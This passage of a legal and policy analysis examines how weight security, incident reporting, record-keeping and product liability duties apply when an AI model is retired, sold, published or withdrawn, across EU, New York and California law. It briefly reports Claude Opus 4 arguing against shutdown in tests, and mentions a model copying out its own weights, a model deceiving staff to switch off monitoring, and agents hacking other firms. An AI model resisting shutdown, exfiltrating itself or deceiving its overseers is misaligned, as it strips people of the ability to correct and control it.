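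| Deletion | Lab A has no copy | Keep records and other evidence, investigate as far as it can, warn anyone running a copy |

The last column combines legal duties with good practice, because the law has gaps at almost every step.

### Guarding stored weights

A thief could do as much harm with M's weights the day after M is retired as the day before. The EU AI Office's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) commits signatories to protecting a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. Taking M off the market therefore wouldn't end Lab A's commitment to protect the weights.

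The Code exempts a model if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. Most old models will eventually qualify. Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, is almost certainly weaker than the best open-weight models of late 2026. The comparison is harder if the old model is still better at something dangerous. For example, M might be worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro at most tasks but better at hacking, an ability Moonshot deliberately limited in Kimi. The Code has no guidance on that case, but it would be reckless for Lab A to relax M's security because a public model is better at other tasks.

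New York's law is harder to apply. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes danger from a developer's "storage" of a frontier model, and a developer has to manage catastrophic risk through its frontier framework. That suggests Lab A's framework should cover M in storage. But the security clause covers only "unreleased" weights, and Lab A has already sold access to M.

M's weights probably still count as unreleased, because API customers never receive them. This reading also fits the reference to storage. California's law uses both phrases, so the same question arises there.

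Even on this reading, Lab A might not have to report a theft of the weights to New York, because theft is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The European Commission treats a serious security breach, including theft of the weights, as a serious incident in itself. Signatories to the Code have five days to report such a breach after learning that their model was involved.

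### Records, incidents and evidence

Suppose Lab A launches M in January 2026 and retires it in January 2029. In June 2034, the lab learns that M helped somebody carry out a deadly attack in 2028. New York law would probably still require Lab A to report this within 72 hours, because the duty covers incidents involving "its frontier models" and has no exception for retired ones. The EU position is less certain, because signatories to the Code track incidents along a model's "entire lifecycle", which may have ended by 2034.

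Lab A's records should still exist. The EU AI Office sets two main periods in the Code:

- Signatories keep technical documentation, including safety test results, for at least ten years after launch. For M, that means until January 2036.
- They keep incident files for at least five years from the incident or the date of the document, whichever is later. A file written in June 2034 must last until June 2039.

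The AI Act itself requires the European representatives of developers based outside the EU to keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years. New York's article requires much less, setting no general period for keeping test results apart from the five-year rule for redacted documents.

The EU's ten-year period for keeping documentation starts at launch. If Lab A stored M until 2050, it could lawfully discard the documentation 14 years before it deleted the weights. Anyone who stole or revived M after that would have a working model with no record of its known dangers. Lab A should keep the documentation for as long as it keeps the weights.

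The weights can also be evidence. An investigator trying to find out whether M gave the attacker useful help would want to rerun the same version with the same system prompt, filters and settings. None of the AI laws covered here expressly requires Lab A to keep the weights for this purpose.

Ordinary court rules may require a company to keep a retired model. In American federal courts, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If it carelessly loses electronic records that cannot be replaced, the judge can order measures to repair the damage to the other side's case. If it destroyed the records to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume they were unfavorable to the company, or even decide the case against it. Lab A could therefore have to keep M after receiving a letter from a victim's lawyer, but the rule would not apply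 if Lab A had no reason to expect a lawsuit.

### When the EU's duties end

The European Commission describes a model's lifecycle as covering its "development, market availability, and use". Documentation must stay up to date and the assessment of systemic risks must continue throughout. Development and market availability are fairly easy to date, but use could continue for decades.

Under the Code's glossary, post-market monitoring ends when the developer retires the model "from being made available on the market". The glossary also defines use to include use by the developer "or other actors". If a hospital still runs its own copy of M after Lab A stops selling it, M is still in use and so arguably still in its lifecycle. On that reading, the lifecycle of a popular open-weight model might never end.

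The Commission would probably demand less work for a model that three hospitals use than for one with 50 million customers, because its guidelines require measures to be proportionate to the risk. If Lab A stores M but nobody runs it, the lifecycle has probably ended, because storage isn't in the Commission's list. The Code's security commitment still covers storage.

#### Launched before August 2025, withdrawn before August 2027

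Suppose instead that Lab A launched M in June 2025, so it has until 2 August 2027 to comply, but it withdraws M in June 2027. It is unclear whether Lab A ever owes the full duties for M.

Read literally, *Article 111* of the EU AI Act still applies to M. It covers models that "have been placed on the market" before August 2025, and it has no exception for models withdrawn before the August 2027 deadline. The opposing argument is that M's lifecycle has ended by then, so there is nothing left to assess or keep up to date. This argument is probably right if nobody still uses M, because the documentation is mainly for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It is much weaker if Lab A still runs M internally or a customer has a copy.

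Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and retired it from its own platforms in June 2026, almost seven weeks before the Commission could impose fines and more than a year before the compliance deadline. If no other platform still offers the model and nobody uses it internally, Anthropic may never have to meet the full duties for it.

Anthropic released Opus 4's successor, Opus 4.1, on 5 August 2025, three days after the duties began. If Opus 4.1 was a new model, it had no two-year grace period. But if it was a further development of Opus 4, the Commission would treat the two as one model, and Opus 4.1 may have shared Opus 4's deadline.

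A developer could exploit the deadline by retiring an old model in July 2027 to avoid documenting it. The European Commission has reduced the incentive by letting providers omit information about old training data that is unavailable or too burdensome to recover, as long as they disclose and justify the gap. It also doesn't require providers to retrain an old model where they can't undo past actions.

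If Lab A brought M back in 2028, the full duties would apply at once because the deadline would have passed. Someone else could also acquire duties for a modified version of M while Lab A had none. *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, concludes that a third party that significantly changes an old model after 2 August 2025 should have to follow the rules for its modified version, though it expects difficulties in practice. Company B could therefore have to document its changes to a model whose original training nobody had documented for regulators.

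### Anthropic's promise to keep weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". The promise also covers models that it puts to significant internal use from then on. Anthropic didn't promise to keep old models available, because the cost of doing so rises roughly in proportion to the number of models.

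Anthropic will also interview each model before retirement and store the transcript with the weights, along with its own analysis of how people used the model. The company will record any preferences the model expresses about future models but hasn't promised to follow them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement. It asked for a standard interview procedure and more support for users attached to a particular model, and Anthropic acted on both requests.

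Anthropic made the promise partly for safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being shut down and replaced, and it sometimes misbehaved when the testers left it no ethical way to object. Anthropic hopes models will be less inclined to resist retirement if the process is less troubling to them. It also wants to let researchers study old models and, "most speculatively", to protect the models' welfare in case their experiences or preferences matter morally.

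The announcement cites no experiment showing that the promise changes behaviour. Researchers could test this fairly easily by running the same shutdown scenarios with and without telling the model that its weights will be kept. The promise might not reassure a model. The philosophical essay *Model weight preservation*, from Meditations on Digital Minds, compares storing a model's weights to storing a dead person's DNA, which wouldn't keep the person alive. The essay still supports the promise as a precedent for cooperating with AI systems and avoiding irreversible decisions.

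#### Claude Opus 3

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, the first model to go through the full process. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users of Anthropic's chat service can still choose the model, and others can request access through the API. Opus 3's interview answers included a request for somewhere to share its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter. Staff review the essays before posting them but don't edit them. The company hasn't committed to doing the same for other models.

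A retirement like this may not count as one legally. If subscribers in Europe can use Opus 3, Anthropic is still supplying it there in the course of business. If that continues past 2 August 2027, Anthropic will owe a provider's duties for a model it formally retired 19 months earlier. It also needs to keep monitoring the model's users.

#### If Anthropic is sold or closes

Nobody outside Anthropic can probably enforce the promise, which is a voluntary one. Its wording also creates a problem if the company changes hands:

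- If a buyer acquires Anthropic's shares, the company still exists and so does the promise. But the new owner could withdraw it.
- If Anthropic merges directly into another company, it ceases to exist, and the minimum period arguably ends that day. The buyer would own the weights and could keep them or delete them.
- If Anthropic sells only a model's weights, it can honour the promise by keeping a copy, unless the buyer insists on being the only holder.
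- If Anthropic closes, the promise ends when the weights most need somebody to look after them. A liquidator could sell them, delete them, or stop paying for their storage.

An independent archive could solve this if Anthropic gave it an encrypted copy and enough money to guard it for, say, 30 years. Nearly all the money would go on security, because M's two terabytes would cost very little to store. Owners of nuclear plants similarly set money aside for closure. The announcement includes no such arrangement.

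### GPT-4o and other developers

Haggstrom recalls in *On model weight preservation* that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then quickly restored it after a public outcry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would give plenty of notice if it ever retired the model. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. The model remained available through the API at that point.

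Users mostly complained about losing a familiar personality, but there was also a safety argument for retiring the model. GPT-4o was known for flattering its users, and several families had sued OpenAI over deaths they linked to conversations with it. Keeping it available could have prolonged that harm. Removing it suddenly could also have hurt people who depended on it, which is a reason for longer notice and better support during the change. Because of the lawsuits, OpenAI presumably also has to preserve the relevant versions of GPT-4o as evidence.

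OpenAI and Google don't appear to have made a public promise like Anthropic's to keep the weights of retired models. xAI has sometimes published its old models instead. In August 2025 it released the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year. A published model will very likely outlast its developer, and publication ends the developer's duty under the Code to guard the weights. But publication suits only models that are safe enough for anyone to alter.

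### Withdrawing an open-weight model

Runway, which makes AI video tools, published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the dataset that supplied the model's training images. The observatory recommended that distributors withdraw versions of the model without added safeguards where feasible. Runway deleted its Hugging Face pages in August 2024 without giving a public reason. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working, but developers could switch to copies that other people had posted.

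Deleting the page may have reduced casual downloads, but it also removed the original documentation and the most obvious place to post a warning. If Lab A had published M and later found a serious flaw, it would do better to remove the download but keep the page. The page could describe the flaw, list the affected files so that people could recognise copies, and link to a safer version.

In the EU, Lab A's duty under the Code to guard M's weights ended when it published them. Its duty to monitor M on the market may end when it withdraws M, or may continue if other companies still supply copies. People are still using M, so the model's lifecycle arguably continues, and so does Lab A's duty to report the serious incidents it hears about.

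No AI statute covered here clearly requires Lab A to warn people who have copies. The UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* comes closest. Under it, developers who can't fix a security threat should tell the organisations that operate the system, which should pass on the risks and recommended actions to their users. Under product liability law in many US states, a seller should also warn past customers of a serious danger if it can identify and reach them, although it isn't settled whether a model counts as a product. Lab A can email a hospital that bought a copy under licence, but for anonymous downloaders the most it can do is post a public notice.

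### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing national-security concerns. Access began to return the next day, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026).

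Such a withdrawal ends almost none of the developer's safety duties. If the same thing happened to M, Lab A would still have to guard the weights of a model the government considered dangerous enough to restrict, and investigate incidents from before the order. Because M wouldn't be a new model when it came back, New York would require a new transparency report only if Lab A had substantially modified it. M wouldn't be new to the EU market either. The public could therefore learn very little about what the government had found or what Lab A had changed.

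Customers would be worse off than in an ordinary retirement, because a promise of 60 days' notice can't override a government order. A hospital that relied on M would have to switch to another model overnight, perhaps without testing it. Lab A could reduce that risk by naming a fallback model in advance and giving customers time to test it.

The EU has a comparable power. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a provider to recall a model from the market. An order to withdraw a model works best when the developer runs every copy itself.

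### Keep the weights or delete them?

Haggstrom makes the main case against promising to preserve every model. Suppose Anthropic discovers, months after release, that a model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. If it keeps the weights, someone might steal them, or the model itself or another AI might copy them out. Haggstrom concludes that Anthropic should then break its promise, and that it shouldn't have made a promise it might have to break. Meditations on Digital Minds finds the worry fairly compelling and suggests adding safety exceptions, which it argues would make the promise more believable.

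Even a small risk of theft adds up. If the chance is 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one theft in 20 years is about 9.5%:

1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 0.095

The harm from a theft usually falls over time, however, because public models catch up. Stealing a ten-year-old model would be pointless if anyone could download a better one. The exception is a model with a dangerous ability that later public models lack, perhaps because their developers deliberately left it out.

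Deletion has drawbacks too. It destroys evidence that victims may need and prevents researchers from finding out how the danger arose. It is also hard to complete, since Lab A would have to find every backup and get every cloud host and licensee to delete their copies. If Lab A missed one, that copy could still be stolen after the lab had stopped guarding against theft.

In an emergency, Lab A can shut M down in minutes and decide later what to do with the weights. Until then, it could move them to an encrypted drive with no network connection and divide the key among several people. A commenter on Haggstrom's essay proposed a similar offline store, where safety researchers could study the model until a fixed deletion date.

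For most models, keeping the weights offline is a better default than deleting them, because they may be useful and nobody can recreate them exactly. Lab A should delete M if M has an exceptionally dangerous ability that no public model matches and Lab A can't store it securely. Before deleting M, Lab A should let investigators test it. If a lawsuit is pending, Lab A should also ask the court for permission, since the judge may be able to arrange for experts to examine M first.

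## Who reports and who pays when a transferred model causes harm

The duty to report an accident is separate from the duty to compensate its victims, and a company may have one without the other. If Company B runs Model M for a clinic in Germany and a patient dies, Lab A may have to tell the authorities even though B knew about the death first. Whether the family can recover money from Lab A, Company B or both depends on general laws about defective products and careless conduct.

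### What triggers a report

Under the text published by the New York State Legislature, a frontier developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The law sets this level at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
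- Loss of control of the model causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its frontier developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes a similar list for California. Both states set a high bar for reporting. If M recommends a fatal dose to one patient, neither law appears to require a report, because a wrong answer isn't obviously a loss of control. Even a very destructive cyberattack may not be reportable if a hacker directed M throughout, because the definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

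The EU's AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a single death can be enough to require a report. The voluntary code of practice sets deadlines, which range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

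| | New York | California | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Provider of a systemic-risk model that has signed the code |
| Usual deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days; 10 days for a death |
| Urgent cases | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure |
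| Who receives the usual report | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services | EU AI Office |
| Start date | 1 January 2027 | January 2026 | Duty since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

In New York, the 72-hour period starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The 24-hour warning goes to a suitable authority, such as the police. Signatories to the EU code also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

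If B builds a high-risk system on M, B will have its own reporting duty under Article 73 of the AI Act. Draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025) treat that duty as separate from model providers' reporting duty. B's duty will probably have little effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply.

It is uncertain how the EU rules apply even to a developer that still holds its model. The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms, and lawyers disputed whether the EU AI Act covered that conduct (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that an OpenAI incident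 involving Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents might not be.

### Who knows, and who must report

Suppose Lab A has sold the weights of model M to B. One of B's customers runs M as an unsupervised agent, and it attacks a power grid in Germany. More than 50 people die. On 1 March, B works out from its logs that M carried out the attack. Lab A learns this from a journalist on 12 March.

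Lab A's deadline would be 14 March under the EU code, 15 March in New York and 27 March in California. But the authorities have already lost 11 days, because B isn't a frontier developer and has no duty to report under either state law. B could use the channel that New York must open to the public. The state office must review developers' reports, but it only "may" review reports from the public.

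In New York, Lab A's own duty depends on whether M is still one of "its frontier models".

*After a licence,* Lab A must report what it learns, no matter whose computers M was running on, because it made M and still owns it.

*After publication,* Lab A must still report incidents involving the original M. It is less clear whether a version that a stranger has fine-tuned also counts as Lab A's model. If the original M materially contributed to the harm, Lab A would be wise to report the incident.

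*After a sale,* the definitions slightly favour reading "its" as the models Lab A made, not the ones it owns. Elsewhere in the law, though, that reading would require Lab A's framework to cover M, and Lab A can't apply safeguards to a model that B controls. A court might therefore prefer the ownership reading throughout. For incident reports, the authorship reading is still better, because under the ownership reading nobody would have to report. An unnecessary report would also take Lab A little work, since it needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved.

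Neither reading covers M deceiving B. The fourth kind of incident must involve deceiving the "frontier developer", so if M tricked B's staff into switching off B's monitoring, nobody would have to report it to New York until someone was hurt.

New York also doesn't expressly require developers to search for incidents involving models they have transferred, although large developers must describe in their frameworks how they identify such incidents. The EU code goes further by requiring signatories to follow news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give downstream developers and users a clear way to report problems, though B doesn't have to use it.

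Companies may hesitate to report because they fear a lawsuit. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission does not consider a report an admission of wrongdoing. New York exempts the reports from public-records requests, but that exemption doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering Lab A to hand over the underlying evidence.

### The EU's new liability rules

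The EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lets an injured person claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The claimant has to prove that a product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage.

The Directive covers products marketed from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the original text, which would have started coverage a day later. Lab A already sells M in Europe, so the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software, probably governs its existing product. A copy delivered to a hospital in 2027 might come under the new rules, as a newly built car of an old design would, but it is unclear whether each copy of software counts as a separate product. To test the new rules,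 suppose instead that Lab A first launches M in January 2027.

*Software is a product,* whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The Directive's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) mention AI systems but not AI models. M would at least be a component of any product that B builds on it. If M made that product defective, a victim could claim the full amount from Lab A or from B, and whichever paid could then try to recover a share from the other. Lab A would have a defence if the defect came from B's design or from B's instructions to Lab A.

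Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, including death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of personal data. A patient injured by a wrong dose could claim, but a hospital couldn't claim for deleted records or a job applicant for discrimination. Other laws might help the hospital or the applicant.

*Proof is easier than usual.* A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence it has been ordered to produce. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how M works internally.

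A company that puts its name on a product and presents itself as the manufacturer is liable as one. If B buys M and sells it as "B-GPT", B can therefore owe compensation for harm caused by M's defects, even though B probably isn't M's provider under the AI Act. If Lab A is outside the EU, victims can also sue the importer or Lab A's authorised representative.

#### Control after the launch

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. It loses that defence if the defect came from something within its control, such as an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer counts as having control if it can supply updates itself or through someone else.

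| What Lab A does with M | Lab A's likely position under the Directive |
|---|---|
| Serves it through an API | Liable for defects at launch and for those its later updates introduce |
| Licenses a copy to a hospital | Still in control if it can supply updates, but not at fault if the hospital fails to install one |
| Sells the weights and gives up any role in updates | Liable for defects M had when it left Lab A's control |
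| Publishes the weights commercially | Liable for defects at release; later control is disputed |
| Retires it | Still liable for old defects, and perhaps for missing safety updates if it could supply them |

The Directive doesn't itself require anyone to supply updates. It makes Lab A pay if their absence leaves M defective and injures somebody.

#### When B changes M

Someone who substantially modifies a product "outside the manufacturer's control" and then supplies it also becomes a manufacturer. Product-safety rules may define which changes are substantial. If they don't, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and creates or increases a hazard.

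That test does not depend on compute, unlike the one-third test in the AI Act guidelines. B could become a manufacturer by fine-tuning M on 1 billion tokens if this turned a general model into a dangerous medical one. Hacker and Holweg would rather align the two laws, so that a company becomes the new provider and the new manufacturer at the same time, which would be simpler for businesses. But if regulators kept a test based only on compute, copying it into liability law would leave some victims of dangerous changes that use little compute with one fewer company to sue.

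If Lab A's licence allows B to fine-tune M, B's change may be within Lab A's control, because control includes authorising or consenting to a modification. Lab A couldn't then argue that the defect arose later, and B might not become a manufacturer merely by modifying M. B would still be one if it sold the result under its own name. On a literal reading, an open licence that lets anyone alter M could leave Lab A liable for thousands of versions it has never seen. A court might well reject that result and require consent to a particular change. The recitals support that reading for components, where making integration technically possible, or not forbidding it, doesn't count as consent.

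#### Free software

The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who posts a model as a hobby is exempt. If B puts that model into a paid product, B is liable for its defects and the volunteer isn't.

Lab A would have trouble using this exemption because it is a business and publishing M might promote its paid API. Under the recitals, free products can still be commercial, for example in a sponsoring campaign. Use restrictions in M's licence could also disqualify M, because the recitals describe free software as software that anyone may run, copy, change and share.

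#### Time limits

A victim has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and whom to sue. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. For M, launched in January 2027, the ten-year period ends in January 2037. If B releases a substantially modified version in 2030, that version gets a new ten-year period ending in 2040. Ordinary updates don't restart the period.

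#### National law

EU countries have to write the Directive into national law by 9 December. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no publicly known progress.

Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week (press release, 2026, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). Austria's government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country writes it into national law, so an Austrian victim might have to rely on the old law. Judges would interpret it in line with the Directive as far as the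 old law's wording allowed.

The national laws will also differ a little. Most of the countries compared in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) have kept a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland's draft leaves it out. The difference matters for AI because researchers often discover a new kind of jailbreak after a model's release. If Lab A still controls M, it can't rely only on what scientists knew at launch, because what they learned while it had control also counts.

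### The United States and the Garcia case

Victims in the United States mainly bring two kinds of claim. A negligence claim requires them to show that a company owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and caused their injury. A product liability claim requires them to show that a product had a defective design, a manufacturing fault or an inadequate warning, but state law often doesn't require them to prove carelessness. Courts haven't settled whether AI software is a product.

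When one company's technology goes into another's product, many states apply a special rule for component makers. The supplier is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier played a substantial part in integrating it and the integration made the product defective. A supplier isn't liable merely for providing a sound component that someone else uses badly.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the main test of that rule for AI. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after using Character.AI's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google that October. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive practices, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025).

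Google's licensing and hiring deal with Character.AI came six months after Setzer's death, so it couldn't by itself make Google responsible. According to Fortune, the lawyers argued that the founders had already developed the underlying technology at Google while working on its LaMDA model, and left in 2021 after Google refused to release their chatbot.

Google asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that the complaint identified no proprietary Google component in the app and didn't show that Google had substantially participated in integrating one. In May 2025 the court let all but one of the claims continue. The law firm Winston & Strawn (2025) explains that the court relied on allegations that Character.AI had built the app on Google's architecture and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology. The court treated the harmful conversations as the result of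 alleged design defects in the app. It dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google told Law360 that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it.

The ruling was important but preliminary. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the court didn't find that Google had supplied a defective component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before the court could decide that question. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the agreement covered the company, its founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court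 dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause.

No 2026 ruling appears to decide whether an original developer or a cloud host must pay for harm from another company's version of a model. The pending suits against OpenAI may not settle this, because OpenAI both trained its models and ran the chatbot.

If B's medical assistant injures an American patient, Lab A would therefore face the most risk if M was already unsafe when B received it, or if Lab A's engineers had helped build the assistant. The second possibility might lead Lab A's lawyers to advise its safety staff not to help B with the integration, even though their help could prevent the injury.

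### Should the company in control pay?

One argument is that liability should follow control. After a sale, only B can monitor and restrict how people use M, and it has more reason to do so if it has to pay for the harm. Making Lab A pay won't change how B behaves.

But a rule that only the company in control pays would reward Lab A for giving up control. Suppose Lab A spends $20 million a year monitoring M's API, and M still causes $10 million of harm. If Lab A published the weights, there would be no monitoring and the harm would be $100 million. Publishing would cut Lab A's costs from $30 million to zero but raise the total cost to society from $30 million to $100 million. Lost API income would usually discourage Lab A from doing this, but not if M was an old model that earned very little.

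The law can reduce this problem by treating the release itself as something Lab A controls. Under the Directive, Lab A remains liable for defects M had when it left Lab A's control. If M's safeguards worked on release day but anyone could remove them with a little fine-tuning, it is hard to say whether M was defective. The answer depends on how much safety the public can expect from a downloadable model, which no court has decided.

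### Should the original developer pay?

The alternative is to leave liability with Lab A no matter who acquires M. Lab A chose the training data, ran the safety tests and decided to release M. The lab is also easy to identify, while M may pass through a dozen companies before it causes harm. And Lab A couldn't escape its obligations by selling M to a company with no assets.

But this could stop Lab A from selling M to a company that would make better use of it. Suppose M is worth $2 billion to Lab A and $2.5 billion to B. If B never has to pay for harm, it takes little care, and Lab A expects $600 million in claims. Even if B paid the full $2.5 billion, Lab A would expect to be left with only $1.9 billion, so it would keep M. If B had to pay for harm, it would spend $50 million on safeguards and reduce the expected claims to $100 million. M would then be worth $2.35 billion to B after those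 costs, so both companies could gain from a sale.

A contract can solve much of this problem if B agrees to cover Lab A's losses and can afford to. A lab that publishes its weights has no such agreement with anonymous downloaders, so it would lack this protection unless the law provided a safe harbour.

Neither rule works well alone. It makes more sense for Lab A to pay for defects M had when A transferred it, and for B to pay for what B adds or neglects. If a victim can't tell which of these caused the harm, both should be liable and can settle their shares afterwards. The Directive comes fairly close to this.

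Hacker and Holweg suggest dividing the blame by running the original M under standard conditions, if somebody has kept it, to see whether it behaves badly too. If it doesn't, the fault probably lies with B's changes or B's use. They think the original developer generally shouldn't be held responsible for risks that arise only from a customer's setting, unless it failed to give adequate instructions or warnings. Investigators would need many runs, because M can answer the same question differently each time. A clean result also wouldn't clear Lab A if the defect was that ordinary fine-tuning destroyed M's safeguards.

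### Indemnities and insurance

An *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's losses. B might agree to pay any claim against Lab A that arises from B's use of M. This shifts the cost from Lab A to B, but the victim can still sue Lab A, because under the Directive a contract can't limit an injured person's rights. If a court orders Lab A to pay €50 million and B has only €5 million, Lab A has to pay the other €45 million itself.

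An indemnity can't transfer a statutory reporting duty either. B could promise to reimburse Lab A's fine if B's delay makes Lab A miss a deadline, but courts sometimes refuse to enforce such promises because they weaken the penalty.

The Directive protects some small software companies by letting large manufacturers that build the companies' software into their products agree not to seek repayment from them. Victims can still sue the small companies directly. According to Freeman and colleagues, the draft laws in Germany and Slovakia left out the rule on these agreements, and the German government explained that ordinary contract law already allows them.

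Reed Smith advises companies to settle in their contracts who supplies safety updates and who gets access to the information needed to defend against a claim. That access is especially useful after a model changes hands, because Lab A will have M's training and test records, B will have the logs of what M did, and either may need the other's evidence in court.

*Insurance* lets a company swap an uncertain large loss for a regular premium, and it gives victims a better chance of being paid if the company fails. An insurer might also charge less if B monitors M properly. But policies cap what they cover, so if M causes $1 billion of damage and B has $200 million of cover, the remaining $800 million falls on B, on any other liable company, or on the victims. Insurers also commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing and problems the customer knew about when it bought the policy, and many won't pay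 regulatory fines.

Existing insurance policies may not fit the new European rules. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice for German insurance brokers, warns of possible gaps in business cover from 9 December. Many liability policies also pay only for claims that arrive while the policy is in force. If Lab A sells M, cancels its insurance and closes, someone who makes a claim four years later may have neither a company nor an insurer to claim against. The sale contract could require Lab A to buy "run-off" cover, which continues after a business stops trading. That cover would have to last until at least January 2037 to match the Directive's ordinary ten-year limit.

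## How other industries transfer safety duties

No AI law requires Company B to get permission before it buys Model M, or to show that it can run M safely. American law is stricter about transfers of some other dangerous or sensitive assets.

| Regime | What triggers it | Who must consent | What the new holder takes on | What the old holder keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | Any transfer of the licence, or of control over its holder | The nuclear regulator, in writing and beforehand | The licence and its conditions | Usually no licence duties after a full transfer |
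| Medicine | A new owner for the drug's application | Nobody, but both owners must notify the regulator | The old owner's promises in the application | Possible liability for past harm |
| Offshore oil lease | Sale of the lease | The offshore regulator | Later obligations, existing problems and closure | Every obligation that arose before approval |
| Car recalls (General Motors) | Sale in bankruptcy | The bankruptcy court | Recalls, and the liabilities the sale agreement lists | All other liabilities, as far as its remaining assets go |
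| Personal data (23andMe) | Sale in bankruptcy | The bankruptcy court, after an independent report | Privacy promises | Earlier claims, as far as its remaining assets go |
| Dangerous pathogen | Each transfer to another organisation | A health or agriculture agency, beforehand | All the duties of a registered holder | All the duties for any stock it retains |

### Nuclear reactors

A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run an American reactor, and can't transfer that licence without the NRC's written consent. The rule, *Transfer of licenses* in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers both voluntary transfers and involuntary ones, such as those in bankruptcy. It also covers indirect transfers. If another company bought the shares of a reactor's owner, the licence holder would stay the same, but the NRC would still have to approve the change of control.

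The buyer must supply as much information about its technical and financial qualifications as a first-time applicant. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor License Transfers* describes the main checks:

- *Skill.* The NRC asks whether the buyer can run the plant safely. How closely it looks depends on how much the plant's staff and organisation will change.
- *Operating money.* Unless the buyer is an electric utility, the NRC compares its sources of revenue with the plant's projected costs for five years.
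- *Closure money.* The buyer must have access to enough money to dismantle the plant after it shuts.
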